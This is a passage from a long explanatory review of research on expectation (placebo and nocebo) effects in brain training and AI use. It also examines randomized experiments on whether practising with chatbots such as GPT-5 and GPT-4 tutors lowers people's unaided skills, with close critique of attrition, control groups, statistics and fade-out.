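In 2016, Foroughi and colleagues tested how much expectations alone could affect the results of brain training. According to Cosmos' *Is brain training a sham?*, they recruited university students with two flyers. One advertised a study of "brain training and cognitive enhancement" and mentioned research showing that memory training can increase fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The other offered course credit and didn't mention the study's purpose. Everyone took a test of fluid intelligence, did the same hour of training and took another test the next day.

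Students who had answered the brain-training flyer improved by the equivalent of 5 to 10 IQ points, and the others didn't improve. According to BOLD's *Is brain training driven by a placebo effect?*, Foroughi chose a single hour of training because it was too short to have any real effect. So the training is unlikely to explain the gain.

The experiment's weakness is that the students chose which flyer to answer. The two groups were similar in intelligence and motivation and did equally well on the training tasks, but Masurovsky notes that those who answered the brain-training flyer believed more strongly that intelligence can change. The flyer may have attracted people who try harder the second time they take a test, without changing what anyone believed. Foroughi's best guess was that these students put in more effort or believed in themselves more, but he acknowledged that he had no evidence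 for this.

Katz and colleagues later used similar flyers with 20 sessions of training, and their two groups improved equally, according to Denkinger and colleagues. But the neutral flyer offered considerable pay and the hopeful one offered none, so money may have made up for a lack of belief in the training.

Foroughi's team also found that 17 of 19 earlier studies had openly recruited people for cognitive or brain training. He said in George Mason University's *Positive Results From Brain Training Programs May Stem From Placebo Effects* that the findings did not invalidate earlier work, and there is a good reason to agree. When a study recruits people who believe in brain training and assigns them at random, both groups include believers. But bias arises if the control activity is obviously not brain training, because believers in the control group then know that they have missed out.

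Parong, Seitz and colleagues (2022), in *Expectation effects in working memory training*, avoided self-selection by assigning beliefs at random. Participants trained at home for 20 sessions of 20 minutes, either on a memory task or on trivia questions. Half of each group were told that the training would improve their performance on a set of cognitive tests, and the other half were told that it would make their performance worse. Halfway through, the researchers reinforced these messages with a test that was secretly easier for participants told to expect improvement and harder for the others.

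On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, people given the hopeful message rated the benefits of training at 5.2 on average, and those given the gloomy message rated them at 4.1. The experiment therefore compared optimism with neutrality rather than pessimism. After training, people given the hopeful message did better across ten cognitive tests than those given the gloomy one, and the memory group did better than the trivia group. The two effects appeared simply to add together.

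Belief had a significant effect on four of the ten individual tests, including both tests of fluid intelligence. Training had a significant effect on two, neither of them a test of fluid intelligence. A study that gave only its memory group a reason to expect improvement might therefore have reported a gain in intelligence that came from belief.

A week later the effect of training was still there, but the effect of belief had disappeared from the overall results and remained on only one test. The researchers had told participants about the deception by then, so it is unclear whether the effect of belief faded with time or because participants had learned the truth.

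These results are more fragile than they look. The main analysis included only 125 of the 263 people recruited, because the others dropped out, broke the training rules, had missing data or had extreme scores. The reported p-values (the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect) were 0.044 for belief and 0.027 for training, but both counted only differences in the predicted direction. The two-sided values would be twice as large, 0.088 and 0.054, which are both above the usual 0.05 threshold.

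Parong and colleagues also looked for the kinds of people who respond most to expectations, and picked out a few traits, such as extraversion. They rightly described this analysis as exploratory, since four of its 105 tests were significant and about five would be expected by chance.

### Are expectations strong enough to matter?

Several researchers think critics have overstated the role of expectations. Denkinger's co-authors Bavelier and Green are not neutral, since their 2003 paper helped start the interest in action games, but their argument has merit.

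By 2021, Denkinger and colleagues knew of three experiments that had tried to change what people believe about cognitive training, and two of them had found no effect. Rabipour and colleagues told some people that 25 sessions of training would help and told others not to expect any benefit, but the two groups' scores didn't differ. Tsai and colleagues also found no effect over seven sessions. Tiraboschi and colleagues found an effect on one of two attention tests after people played Sudoku and heard that video games were good for them.

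Two later studies cast doubt on that last result. According to Gonçalves and colleagues, Joessel and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with more people and an extra group who expected to get worse. Neither positive nor negative expectations changed performance. Gonçalves and colleagues then replaced Sudoku with ten minutes of a virtual-reality shooting game. Among participants who took the attention test before and after playing, those who had watched an encouraging video were more likely to say that the game had helped them, but they improved no more than the others. The data on improvement were about five times as likely if expectations had no effect as if they had one.

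Studies that measure expectations without trying to change them often suggest that expectations do not explain how well participants do after training. Baniqued, Allen and colleagues (2015), in *Working Memory, Reasoning, and Task Switching Training*, tested a mobile game with six demanding tasks against an active control. Denkinger reports that people in the treatment group expected more improvement, but their expectations did not predict how well they did afterwards. Souders and colleagues, in another of the studies Masurovsky reviewed, found that participants expected more from the control group's puzzles than from the training games. The training group still gained more on a memory test, so expectations are unlikely to explain that difference.

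If expecting to improve makes people try harder, their scores should rise on every test, whereas training should improve only certain abilities. Denkinger and colleagues therefore suggest including tests that the training should not affect. If those scores also rise, expectations probably contributed to the gains. They also suggest a later test in a different laboratory with different staff, because they expect the effect of expectations to fade or to depend on the setting.

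The first check is useful, but it can fail. People in the survey by Boot and colleagues expected different games to improve different things. Someone who believes that a shooting game trains quick vision may try harder on the vision test but not on the vocabulary test, and the result would look just like an effect of training.

Expectations seem to have a small and unreliable effect on measured performance. They more consistently change how well people think they have done. *Placebo- and Nocebo-Effects in Cognitive Neuroenhancement* describes one experiment in which researchers told people that a tone would improve or impair their thinking. This strongly affected people's opinion of their performance but not the performance itself. Still, many of the disputed training effects are also small, so even a small expectation effect could explain them.

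In Rabipour's study, people who had heard that the training worked tended to engage with it more. If this had improved their scores, the improvement would have been real and might have lasted. A scientist who wants to know what the exercises themselves do should subtract such an improvement, but a school deciding whether to buy the program might prefer to count it.

### An AI that is not there

Computer scientists have tested how expectations about AI affect people by telling them that an AI is helping them when it isn't. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Kosch and colleagues told some participants that an AI would watch them through a webcam and choose word puzzles of suitable difficulty. They expected to do better than people without the supposed AI and afterwards felt that they had, but they made about as many errors.

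Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, did find a difference in performance. They had 64 people identify letters that flashed on a screen. For half of the experiment, participants believed an AI was adjusting the pace to their stress, supposedly measured by electrodes on their fingers. For the other half, they believed the AI was off and the pace was random. The pace was actually random throughout.

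Participants took an average of 604 milliseconds to respond with the imaginary AI switched on and 611 without it, and 90.1% of their answers were correct with it, compared with 89.4% without. Both differences are tiny. Ordinary practice made people 23 milliseconds faster between the first and second halves of the experiment, more than three times the 7-millisecond difference between the two conditions. The effect was also no larger among people who believed in the AI than among those who later said they hadn't, which is odd for an effect that was supposed to come from belief.

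More strikingly, it was hard to make people pessimistic about the AI. Half of the participants read that it worsened performance and increased stress, yet they still expected to do better with it. In an online follow-up, all 90 participants read the negative description. Those who had to show they understood it still expected to be faster with the AI, but no longer expected to get more answers right.

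von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, tried a more mundane object. Twenty-eight students clicked on targets with an ordinary office mouse. In one round they believed that machine learning was correcting their jerky movements, and in another that a sensor on their other hand was helping to steer the cursor. They expected to do better with both, but their speed, accuracy and ratings of the mouse didn't change. A study of that size could detect a medium effect and would easily miss one as small as Kloft's.

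All three experiments tested people while they believed the AI was on, and none tested them a week later without it, so the results cover only aided performance. They do show that people expect a lot from AI before they have evidence that it works. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), for instance, students in the control group thought AI would raise their test scores by 25.5 percentage points, but the measured gain was 3.9. Students with such high expectations would believe that being in the control group denied them a large benefit.

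### How belief or loss can look like harm

Brain-training researchers worried mostly about false benefits, but expectations can also create false harms. A nocebo effect is a bad result caused by expecting one. Denkinger and colleagues describe an experiment by Suhr and Gunstad with people who had had a head injury. Those told that the injury might have affected their attention did worse on a memory test, possibly because they lost confidence and tried less hard.

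There is some evidence of the same effect in people without an injury. Turi, Bjørkedal and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence for Cognitive Placebo and Nocebo Effects in Healthy Individuals*, gave 80 people fake brain stimulation along with suggestions about what it would do. Those who expected harm made more erratic choices in a learning task. *Beyond expectations* (2026) reports that a negative suggestion about a harmless sound affected older adults' performance on an attention task. In Joessel's experiment, however, the pessimists did no worse than anyone else.

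A study of chatbot use could easily repeat Suhr and Gunstad's experiment by accident. A participant who has used a chatbot for a term, has read that chatbots harm people's minds, and is then asked to take a thinking test without one can guess what the researchers are looking for. Kloft's participants were hard to discourage, but they were predicting how well they would do *with* the AI. People can believe, without contradicting themselves, that a chatbot improves their work today and weakens their mind in the long run.

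Suppose using a chatbot for a term lowers students' algebra scores by 4 points, and alarming news about chatbots lowers them by another 3, but only among students who have been using one. If the control group averages 70, the chatbot group will average 63, and the study will report a loss of 7 points when using the chatbot caused only 4 of them.

A simplified version of Parong's design could separate the two. Before the test, researchers would truthfully tell a random half of each group that nobody yet knows whether chatbots help or harm learning. If the gap between the groups is 7 points among students who were told nothing and 4 among those who were told this, alarm accounts for 3 of the 7 points. Recruitment also matters, because a poster that reads "Is ChatGPT making you stupid?" will attract different people from one offering course credit.

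Taking AI away from people who are used to it is a separate problem. *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study in which students wrote essays with different amounts of help from ChatGPT. Some reported anxiety when the help was reduced, and one habitual AI user in the group without AI found it very hard to write alone. Song and colleagues conclude that "no AI" is no longer a neutral condition. The study had only 13 students, two of them in the group without AI, so the evidence is close to anecdotal, but the point is fair for regular users of AI.

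The best way to control for the effect of losing a familiar aid is to take one away from both groups. The control group could work with a search engine or a book of worked examples, then lose it on the same day the other group loses the chatbot. If both groups' scores fall by the same amount, the fall probably has more to do with losing a familiar aid than with AI.

Disappointment can work in the opposite direction. Students who hoped for the chatbot and got a textbook may stop trying, which lowers the control group's scores and hides a real harm. They may also work harder to prove a point, which raises the scores and exaggerates the harm. Promising the control group access to the chatbot after the last test would reduce the disappointment.

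### What to compare a chatbot with

Every control group is doing something, so the measured effect of a chatbot is always relative to what the control group does. In the invented example below, students who used an ordinary chatbot for a term score 66 on an algebra test taken without help six months later. The table shows how the measured effect depends on what the comparison group used during the term.

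| Comparison group | Their score | Apparent effect of the chatbot | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 70 | −4 | Are students worse off than if they had worked alone? |
| Web search | 69 | −3 | Is the chatbot worse than the tool it replaces? |
| Static hints, written in advance | 72 | −6 | Is help that responds to the student better or worse than fixed help? |
| Human tutor | 76 | −10 | Would students lose out if a chatbot replaced their tutor? |
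| Restricted chatbot that gives hints but no answers | 71 | −5 | Does it do harm to give full answers? |

All five figures could be correct, and a newspaper could choose any of them for a headline.

A group with no tool gives the simplest comparison, but it also leaves the most possible explanations for any difference between the groups. The chatbot group gets more help, has a novel experience, expects more benefit, and then loses a tool that the other group never had. The comparison is also relevant to few schools, since most students without a chatbot would use something else.

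Web search is a more realistic comparison. It gives both groups a familiar tool that the researchers can later remove. The search group in the MIT essay study served as this kind of comparison. But many search engines now put an AI-written answer above the results, so researchers have to turn those answers off or they will be comparing one AI with another.

Static hints can show whether it matters that the AI responds to the student, but only if their content is otherwise similar to the chatbot's. If the chatbot gives away answers and the hints don't, the comparison tests two things at once. One solution is to build the hint sheet from explanations and answers the chatbot gave to earlier students.

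A human tutor is a demanding standard for a chatbot. If students who use a chatbot score 10 points lower than students with a good tutor, that doesn't mean the chatbot harmed them, because they might have learned even less with neither. Tutors also encourage students and notice when they are unhappy, and control groups are usually meant to rule out effects like these. The comparison can help a school decide how to spend its budget, but it is much less useful for finding out how AI affects cognition.

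The restricted chatbot is the closest to Anguera's single-task game, because it leaves out one feature and keeps the rest. Both groups know they are using AI, and both lose it on the same day. The hint-giving tutor in the school experiment by Bastani and colleagues was this kind of comparison. But it can't detect a harm that both versions share. If hints and full answers both make students less patient, both groups' scores will fall equally and the difference will be zero.

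Even here the groups may have different expectations, since students may think a chatbot that refuses to give answers is broken. Researchers could ask them what they expect, but Denkinger and colleagues point out that asking beforehand may create expectations, while answers given afterwards may reflect how well people think they did. An inexpensive alternative is to copy Boot's survey before the trial starts, by showing both chatbots to people who won't take part and asking how much each would help on each test. If the answers for the two chatbots differ widely, the researchers can still change the restricted version or how they describe it.

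A trial with room for two comparison groups should probably give one a chatbot that only offers hints and have the other keep the tool students used before. If students with the ordinary chatbot do worse than both groups, the likely cause is that it gives full answers. If students with either chatbot do worse than those with the older tool, and by the same amount, the cause is more likely something the chatbots share, and a school that paid to switch to the hint-only one would probably see no benefit.

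## Experiments that take the AI away

In the basic experiment, researchers randomly assign people to practise a task with or without an AI, then take the AI away and give everyone the same test. Teams have done this with schoolchildren, university students, programmers and paid online volunteers. The effects on unaided scores range from a loss of about 0.7 standard deviations to a gain of about 0.3. Differences in how much of the work the AI did probably explain a good part of that range.

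### Three experiments with GPT-5

Liu and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind, with 1,222 people in total. In the first, they paid 354 Americans $2.60 each to work through 15 fraction problems online. The early problems, such as 3/5 + 1/4, took one step, and later ones took up to three. For the first 12 problems, people in the AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it every problem and solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the right answer. The sidebar then disappeared, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants had been told in the instructions that some problems would come without AI, but not which ones.

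People in the AI group solved 57% of those three problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone from the start (d = −0.45). The AI group also skipped more of them (20% vs. 11%). Pay did not depend on correct answers and wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues interpreted skipping a problem as choosing to give up. But some people may not have known how to start.

### How dropping participants can create a gap

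The 17-point difference has a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues wanted to study people who could do basic fractions, so they excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. But almost anyone in the AI group could solve 3 by asking the AI for the answers, so the rule removed people who were weak at fractions from the control group and kept them in the AI group. The analysis excluded 3% of the people assigned to the AI (6 of 191) and 26% of those assigned to work alone (43 of 163).

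Attrition is the loss of participants between assignment and analysis. It does little harm to a comparison if both groups lose similar people at the same rate. Here, randomisation had made the groups alike at the start, but attrition made them differ.

To see how much this could matter, we can add the dropped participants back in and guess how many of the three test problems they would have solved.

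| Assumed score of the dropped people | AI group | Control group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as published | 57% | 74% | −17 points |
| 40% | 56% | 65% | −9 points |
| 20% | 56% | 60% | −4 points |
| 0% | 55% | 54% | +1 point |

The AI group's average hardly changes, because it lost only six people. The control group's average falls a lot, and if the dropped people would have solved nothing, the gap disappears. Someone who cannot solve even 3 of 12 practice problems, four of which take a single step, would probably do badly on a test in which two of the three problems take several steps. A score of 20% for the dropped people is therefore more plausible than 74%. But some of the 43 missing controls may have failed only the attention check and been good at fractions.

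The rule could also have exaggerated the difference in skipping. It excluded a bored person in the control group who skipped every practice problem, because they had solved none, but an equally bored person in the AI group could stay in the analysis by typing "answer?" twelve times.

Researchers usually protect against this by analysing all participants in their assigned groups, whatever they did afterwards. This gives the effect of being offered the treatment, called the intention-to-treat effect. If researchers must exclude people, they should base the exclusions on something measured before the groups start to differ.

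Liu and colleagues addressed this problem in their second experiment, with 667 new people. Everyone first did three one-step problems alone, and the researchers dropped those who solved none of them or failed an attention check. This time the rule removed similar shares of both groups, 11.7% of the AI group and 12.9% of the controls. The control group also got a sidebar with worked solutions to the three opening problems, and lost it when the AI group lost GPT-5. Everyone had already seen those solutions, so the sidebar gave the controls no new information, and losing it was presumably less annoying than losing GPT-5.

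This time the AI group solved 71% of the test problems and the control group 77% (d = −0.20, 95% interval −0.36 to −0.03). The AI group left about one more problem unsolved for every five or six people. It skipped 10% of the problems and the control group 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The control group's score was about the same as in the first experiment, while the AI group's rose by 14 points. We would expect this if weak participants had dropped out of the control group but not the AI group in the first experiment. But the sidebar and the instructions had also changed, and the two experiments' confidence intervals overlap, so we can't tell how much of the original gap came from attrition.

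The third experiment used reading instead of fractions. People read pairs of short texts that disagreed, for example about whether photo essays count as journalism, and chose how one author would answer the other. The 201 participants answered one question unaided, then five with either GPT-5 or a sidebar of test-taking tips, then three with neither. Liu and colleagues analysed 168 of them. The AI group got 76% right and the control group 89% (d = −0.42). The AI group skipped 8% of the questions and the control group 1%. Any answer given in under five seconds, too fast to have read the texts, counted as a skip.

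Unaided scores fell in all three experiments, and the second is large and careful enough to make a small immediate loss believable. The evidence on persistence is weaker. Skipping rose clearly in the first experiment, which had the attrition problem, and in the third, which was the smallest, but it did not rise significantly in the second, which was the largest.

### Why asking for hints may not be what protected people

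At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used GPT-5. The 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems. The 27% who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%.

But people chose for themselves how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may have been less able, less interested or in more of a hurry. The groups had similar scores on the opening problems, which Liu and colleagues take to mean similar skill and motivation, but their own figures suggest otherwise. The remaining 12% of the AI group said they had not used GPT-5, and most of their chat logs were empty. They had practised alone, like the control group, yet they solved 89% of the test problems, 12 percentage points more than the controls. The AI can hardly have helped them, so they must have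 been better at fractions or more motivated from the start, and three easy problems were not enough to show it.

If the opening problems didn't reveal that difference, they could also have failed to reveal one between people who wanted answers and people who wanted hints. Liu and colleagues rightly call this part of their analysis "not necessarily causal". To find out whether the kind of help matters, researchers have to assign it rather than let participants choose.

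### Two tutors in a Turkish high school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, took the AI away in the school experiment with two versions of a GPT-4 tutor. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the procedure. In autumn 2023, about fifty classes in a Turkish high school each had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, the teacher went over a topic, the students practised, and then they took a closed-book exam in which every problem closely resembled one they had just practised. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades, which gave them a reason to try that Liu's volunteers lacked.

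Some classes practised with their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, a plain chat window much like ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same window and model but was instructed to give hints rather than the answer. Teachers had also given it the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

| Marks out of 100 | Books and notes | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 28 | 42 | 65 |
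| Exam without AI | 32 | 27 | 32 |

The widely quoted 17% loss is a drop of about 5 marks relative to the control group's 32. That is about −0.19 standard deviations, close to the result of Liu's second experiment. The GPT Tutor classes did about as well in the exam as the classes with books, and the uncertainty around that result makes a harm or benefit much above 0.1 standard deviations unlikely. Yet the students with GPT Tutor believed they had done significantly better in the exam because of it.

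Bastani and colleagues handled attrition well. In five class sessions, students didn't get the tutor they were supposed to have, in some cases because laptops arrived late, but the researchers still counted them in their assigned groups. Absences did not differ between the groups. The laptops themselves can't explain the loss, since the GPT Tutor classes had them too.

However, the two tutors differed in more than whether they gave answers. GPT Tutor was given the solutions to the practice problems, but GPT Base was not. When Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT Base for the answer to each problem, it was right only 51% of the time. So GPT Base might have harmed students by teaching them wrong methods.

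Bastani and colleagues checked whether students did worse in the exam on the kinds of problem that GPT Base tended to get wrong. They found no clear sign of this for reasoning errors, which were by far the most common. They concluded that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch", and Liu's experiments support this conclusion. In those experiments, GPT-5 had every correct solution and people still did worse afterwards, so an AI doesn't need to be wrong to leave people less prepared.

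### Programmers learning a new library

Most adults learned fractions long ago. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, instead studied people learning something new. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before. Half could use an assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write all the code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts.

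The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. That gap of 17 percentage points is a quarter of the control group's score, much larger than the "17%" in the school experiment. The standardised difference was 0.74, but with only 26 people in each group, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3.

On average, the AI group learned less and saved little time, with no significant difference in speed. Four people in the control group ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it, so the AI group knew less about the material despite getting through more of it. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the control group ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. That seems likely, though they compared the question types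 after the fact. They also told everyone to work as fast as possible for a flat fee of $150, which may have encouraged people to hand the work to the AI.

In online experiments, people assigned to work without AI may use it anyway. This happened in the first two of four pilots that Shen and Tamkin ran before their main study. In the first, 35% of the group without AI used it, and in the second, after stricter warnings, about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a different recruitment site and used screen recordings to check. Liu's only safeguards were asking participants not to use AI, a calculator or Google, and marking decimal answers wrong. Some participants may have cheated during practice as well as on the test. Controls who used AI during practice would have learned less, which would make the loss from AI look too small.

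Shen and Tamkin also watched the recordings of the AI group and sorted people into six styles of use.

| Style of use | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% |
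| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% |
| Kept asking the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% |

Two people are too few to show that generating code first and asking questions later is the best way to learn. As with Liu's hint-seekers, people also chose their own style, and a programmer who asks about concepts during a timed task for a flat fee is probably curious anyway. The four people in the last row were also the slowest, at 31 minutes on average, so time spent with the assistant doesn't by itself produce learning.

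### Making help more expensive

Researchers can vary how tempting the help is while keeping the help itself the same. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people put six objects in order according to five clues, first alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again. The "AI" was a button that revealed the correct place of one object. A solved puzzle earned 1 point, and each press deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in another. A third group had no button.

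People asked for help about twice as often when it was cheap, averaging 6.7 requests against 3.3 when it was expensive. All three groups got faster with practice. Between the first and last phases, people with no help button improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, people with expensive help by 1.66, and people with cheap help by 1.32. We would expect this order if easy help displaces practice, but the evidence is weak. With 124 people in the analysis, the difference between cheap help and no help was significant only in a one-sided test at the 10% level. In the last phase, all three groups were about equally accurate, and the cheap-help group was slower.

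Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent more of each puzzle working alone before asking for help improved more. Once they accounted for this, the number of requests made no difference. This makes sense, because someone who struggles for three minutes and then asks for one object gets practice that someone who presses the button straight away does not. But this analysis again compares people who chose for themselves when to ask for help.

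### Telling people what they are handing over

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of a way to reduce the harm while leaving full answers available. In August 2026, 704 people in Britain were given ten fraction problems to practise on, then six to solve alone. One group had no AI, and four groups had an assistant that offered guidance and gave the full answer only when someone explicitly asked for it.

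Two of the four groups got a short comment after each problem. It described how they had just used the assistant, what that meant for their own practice, and what to notice about their understanding next time, but it didn't tell them how much help to ask for. Maier and colleagues call this metacognitive feedback, meaning feedback about one's own thinking. They also tested a reward in two groups, one of which also got the feedback. A correct answer earned 10 points if the person had asked for no more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. The points were not worth money.

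| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Unaided test score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant and reward | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant, feedback and reward | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a full answer and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half. Both results were significant in the one-sided tests that Maier and colleagues had planned, but would not be in two-sided tests (p = 0.052 and 0.060). The feedback seems to have worked by breaking the habit of asking for full answers. About as many people asked for at least one full answer with feedback as without it, but people who had just asked for one asked again on the next problem 56% of the time with feedback, compared with 70% without it.

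The reward had no significant effect on either outcome. People who got only the reward asked for less help overall, but when they asked, most still wanted the full answer. They also reported more mental effort than people who got only the feedback, and had the lowest test scores of any group, though the low scores could be chance. A school that simply penalised AI use might get a similar result.

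In the first two rows, people with the assistant alone scored 3 points lower than people with no AI, a difference well within chance. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask explicitly for an answer discouraged people from doing so. Fewer than 40% of the assistant-only group ever asked for one, whereas 61% of Liu's AI group mostly used GPT-5 for answers. Another possible reason for the small difference is that Maier and colleagues told people before the practice that the test would measure what they could do alone, and people who expect an exam tend to study for it.

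The two studies don't really contradict each other. In standard deviations, the 3-point difference is about −0.09, with a plausible range of about −0.3 to 0.15, which includes both Liu's −0.20 and no effect.

### A term with AI at 19 universities

In all of these experiments, practice with an AI at best roughly matched practice without one. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), however, reported a gain. Two members of the team, Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, had also worked on the school experiment.

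The trial ran from spring 2025 to spring 2026 and covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics, data analysis and forecasting. Each instructor designed an AI addition to their course. Many built coaching programs that answered questions with questions or tutors that set practice problems, and some had students interview simulated company staff. The researchers grouped similar classes and randomly chose which would use the AI immediately and which would wait a term.

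Some instructors set harder exams than others, so Li and colleagues compared each class with earlier years of the same course under the same instructor. For example, if scores rose by 4 points in the AI classes and by 1 point in the waiting classes, the estimated effect would be 3 points. The researchers used only exams they called "AI-proof", which students took in person under supervision, mostly on paper.

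Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations in an analysis of individual students (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59) and by 0.26 in an analysis of class averages (0.02 to 0.51). Either would be a large effect for an educational programme, but the lower end of each interval is close to zero. Course activity and student satisfaction did not change detectably.

The class averages are probably the safer guide because they included everyone, while the individual scores had a form of unequal attrition. Instructors passed on individual scores for all students in the waiting classes, but in the AI classes only for students who had agreed to share them. On average, about 79% of students agreed. If weaker students were less likely to agree, the individual scores would make the AI classes look better than they were.

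Li and colleagues also excluded many classes, some because the instructor or the curriculum had changed, and ten because students could have used AI in the exams. They had not planned the last exclusion. It is easy to defend, since an exam taken with AI measures aided performance, but a rule that researchers add later deserves a little suspicion. Their main analysis also dropped two classes whose instructors had barely carried out their plans, which departs from intention-to-treat. An alternative analysis that kept them gave similar results.

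The cause of the gain is less clear. Li and colleagues credit instructors' designing the tools, but the trial can't show this because no class received a tool designed by someone else. Students most often said they valued the extra practice and exam preparation, which might have helped in any format. Students in the waiting classes could also use ordinary chatbots at home. The trial therefore measured the benefit of adding a well-supported teaching tool to courses where many students probably used AI already, and a student who uses ChatGPT alone can't expect the same benefit.

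### Which kind of use matters

The table shows the main results on the same scale. The figures for Bastani and Maier are calculated from their published averages and standard deviations.

| Experiment | What the AI provided | Unaided test | Difference from the control group (SD units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fractions with pretest | Full answers on request | Immediately | −0.20 |
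| Liu and colleagues, reading | Full answers on request | Immediately | −0.42 |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Answers, about half of them wrong | Same session | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Hints | Same session | −0.01 |
| Shen and Tamkin | Finished code on request | Same sitting | −0.74 |
| Maier and colleagues, assistant only | Guidance, full answers if people insisted | Same sitting | −0.09 |
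| Li and colleagues, class averages | Coaching, practice and simulations | Course exams | +0.26 |

The losses are largest where people could get the finished work by asking for it. Studies that randomly varied the help, or the temptation to use it, give better evidence than comparisons between rows, where the tasks and the people also differ. GPT Tutor did less harm than GPT Base, expensive help seems to have done less harm than cheap help, and feedback that discouraged people from asking for answers seems to have raised their scores. Each of these results has a weakness, but they all suggest that people learn less when the AI does the part of the task they were supposed to practise.

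Studies that let people choose how to use the AI found the same pattern, with differences that look much larger. In Maier's experiment, the odds of solving a test problem were 32% lower for each additional 10 percentage points of practice problems on which someone asked for the full answer. That figure is adjusted for people's confidence in their own ability, but not for how much they liked hard thinking. People who liked it less asked for more answers and also scored lower, so part of the association may reflect existing differences between people rather than how they used the AI. Persuading a struggling student to ask for hints instead would probably help less than such figures suggest.

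People who used GPT Tutor or received Maier's feedback did about as well as those who had practised without AI, so these designs avoided a loss but didn't produce a gain. The AI in the university trial did produce a gain, possibly because it gave students more practice and feedback than the course had offered before.

### What a test minutes later can show

In the short experiments, people took the test in the same sitting as the practice. Riva and colleagues point out that a drop in performance at that point may come from low motivation or from adjusting to new conditions. Even if it comes from neither, it might not last.

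In Liu's second experiment, the control group had just worked through 11 fraction problems by themselves, and most of the AI group had not. Many adults haven't divided fractions for years, so the controls may have done better because they had warmed up, not because the AI group had lost any skill. A third group that spent the ten minutes on something unrelated would help settle this. If it scored the same as the AI group, using the AI was no worse than not practising. If it scored higher, the AI did some harm of its own. Either way, the controls' advantage might be gone by the next day.

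The programmers' result is easier to interpret because they had never used Trio and so had no knowledge of it to lose. The AI group learned less. But people forget much of what they learn in a half-hour session, so a month later both groups might know almost nothing about Trio, or the controls might have built on their better start and pulled further ahead. Only a later test could show which happened.

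The persistence result also leaves open whether the effect lasts. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so ordinary effort starts to feel slow. An evening of working without AI might reset that sense, or months of daily use might make the change permanent. The experiment gave people three test problems immediately after ten minutes with a chatbot, so its result is consistent with both possibilities.

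## Whether effects persist or fade

A follow-up test shows whether a difference between two groups has held, faded or grown since the exposure ended, or has appeared for the first time months later. In the invented figures below, a gap of −4 means that students who worked with a chatbot for a term scored 4 points lower on an unaided algebra test than students who worked without one.

| Curve | Next day | Two months later | A year later | How it could happen |
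|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | −4 | −4 | −4 | No later lesson goes back over the material |
| Fades | −4 | −2 | 0 | Later lessons teach the chatbot users what they missed |
| Appears late | 0 | −1 | −4 | The chatbot users can do this year's exercises but lack something next year's course needs |
| Grows | −2 | −4 | −6 | Each topic builds on the last, so small gaps add up |

A single test can't show how an effect changes over time. Testing only on the next day gives −4 in the first two rows, and testing only after a year gives −4 in the first and third. An effect that seems to appear late may also have been there from the start, if the first test was so easy that almost everyone got full marks.

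The size of the gap between two groups doesn't show whether either is improving or declining. The gap can stay the same while both groups forget much of what they knew, or shrink while both learn.

### How much usually fades

Chatbots are too new for long follow-ups, but education researchers have tracked the effects of other programmes for decades. When an effect shrinks after a programme ends, they call it fade-out. *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?* (Watts, Hart and Bailey, 2025) pooled 87 randomised trials that tested participants at the end of a programme and again at least six months later. The participants ranged from babies to 14-year-olds. The programmes lasted about seven months on average, and most taught reading, mathematics or social skills, or tried to prevent drug use.

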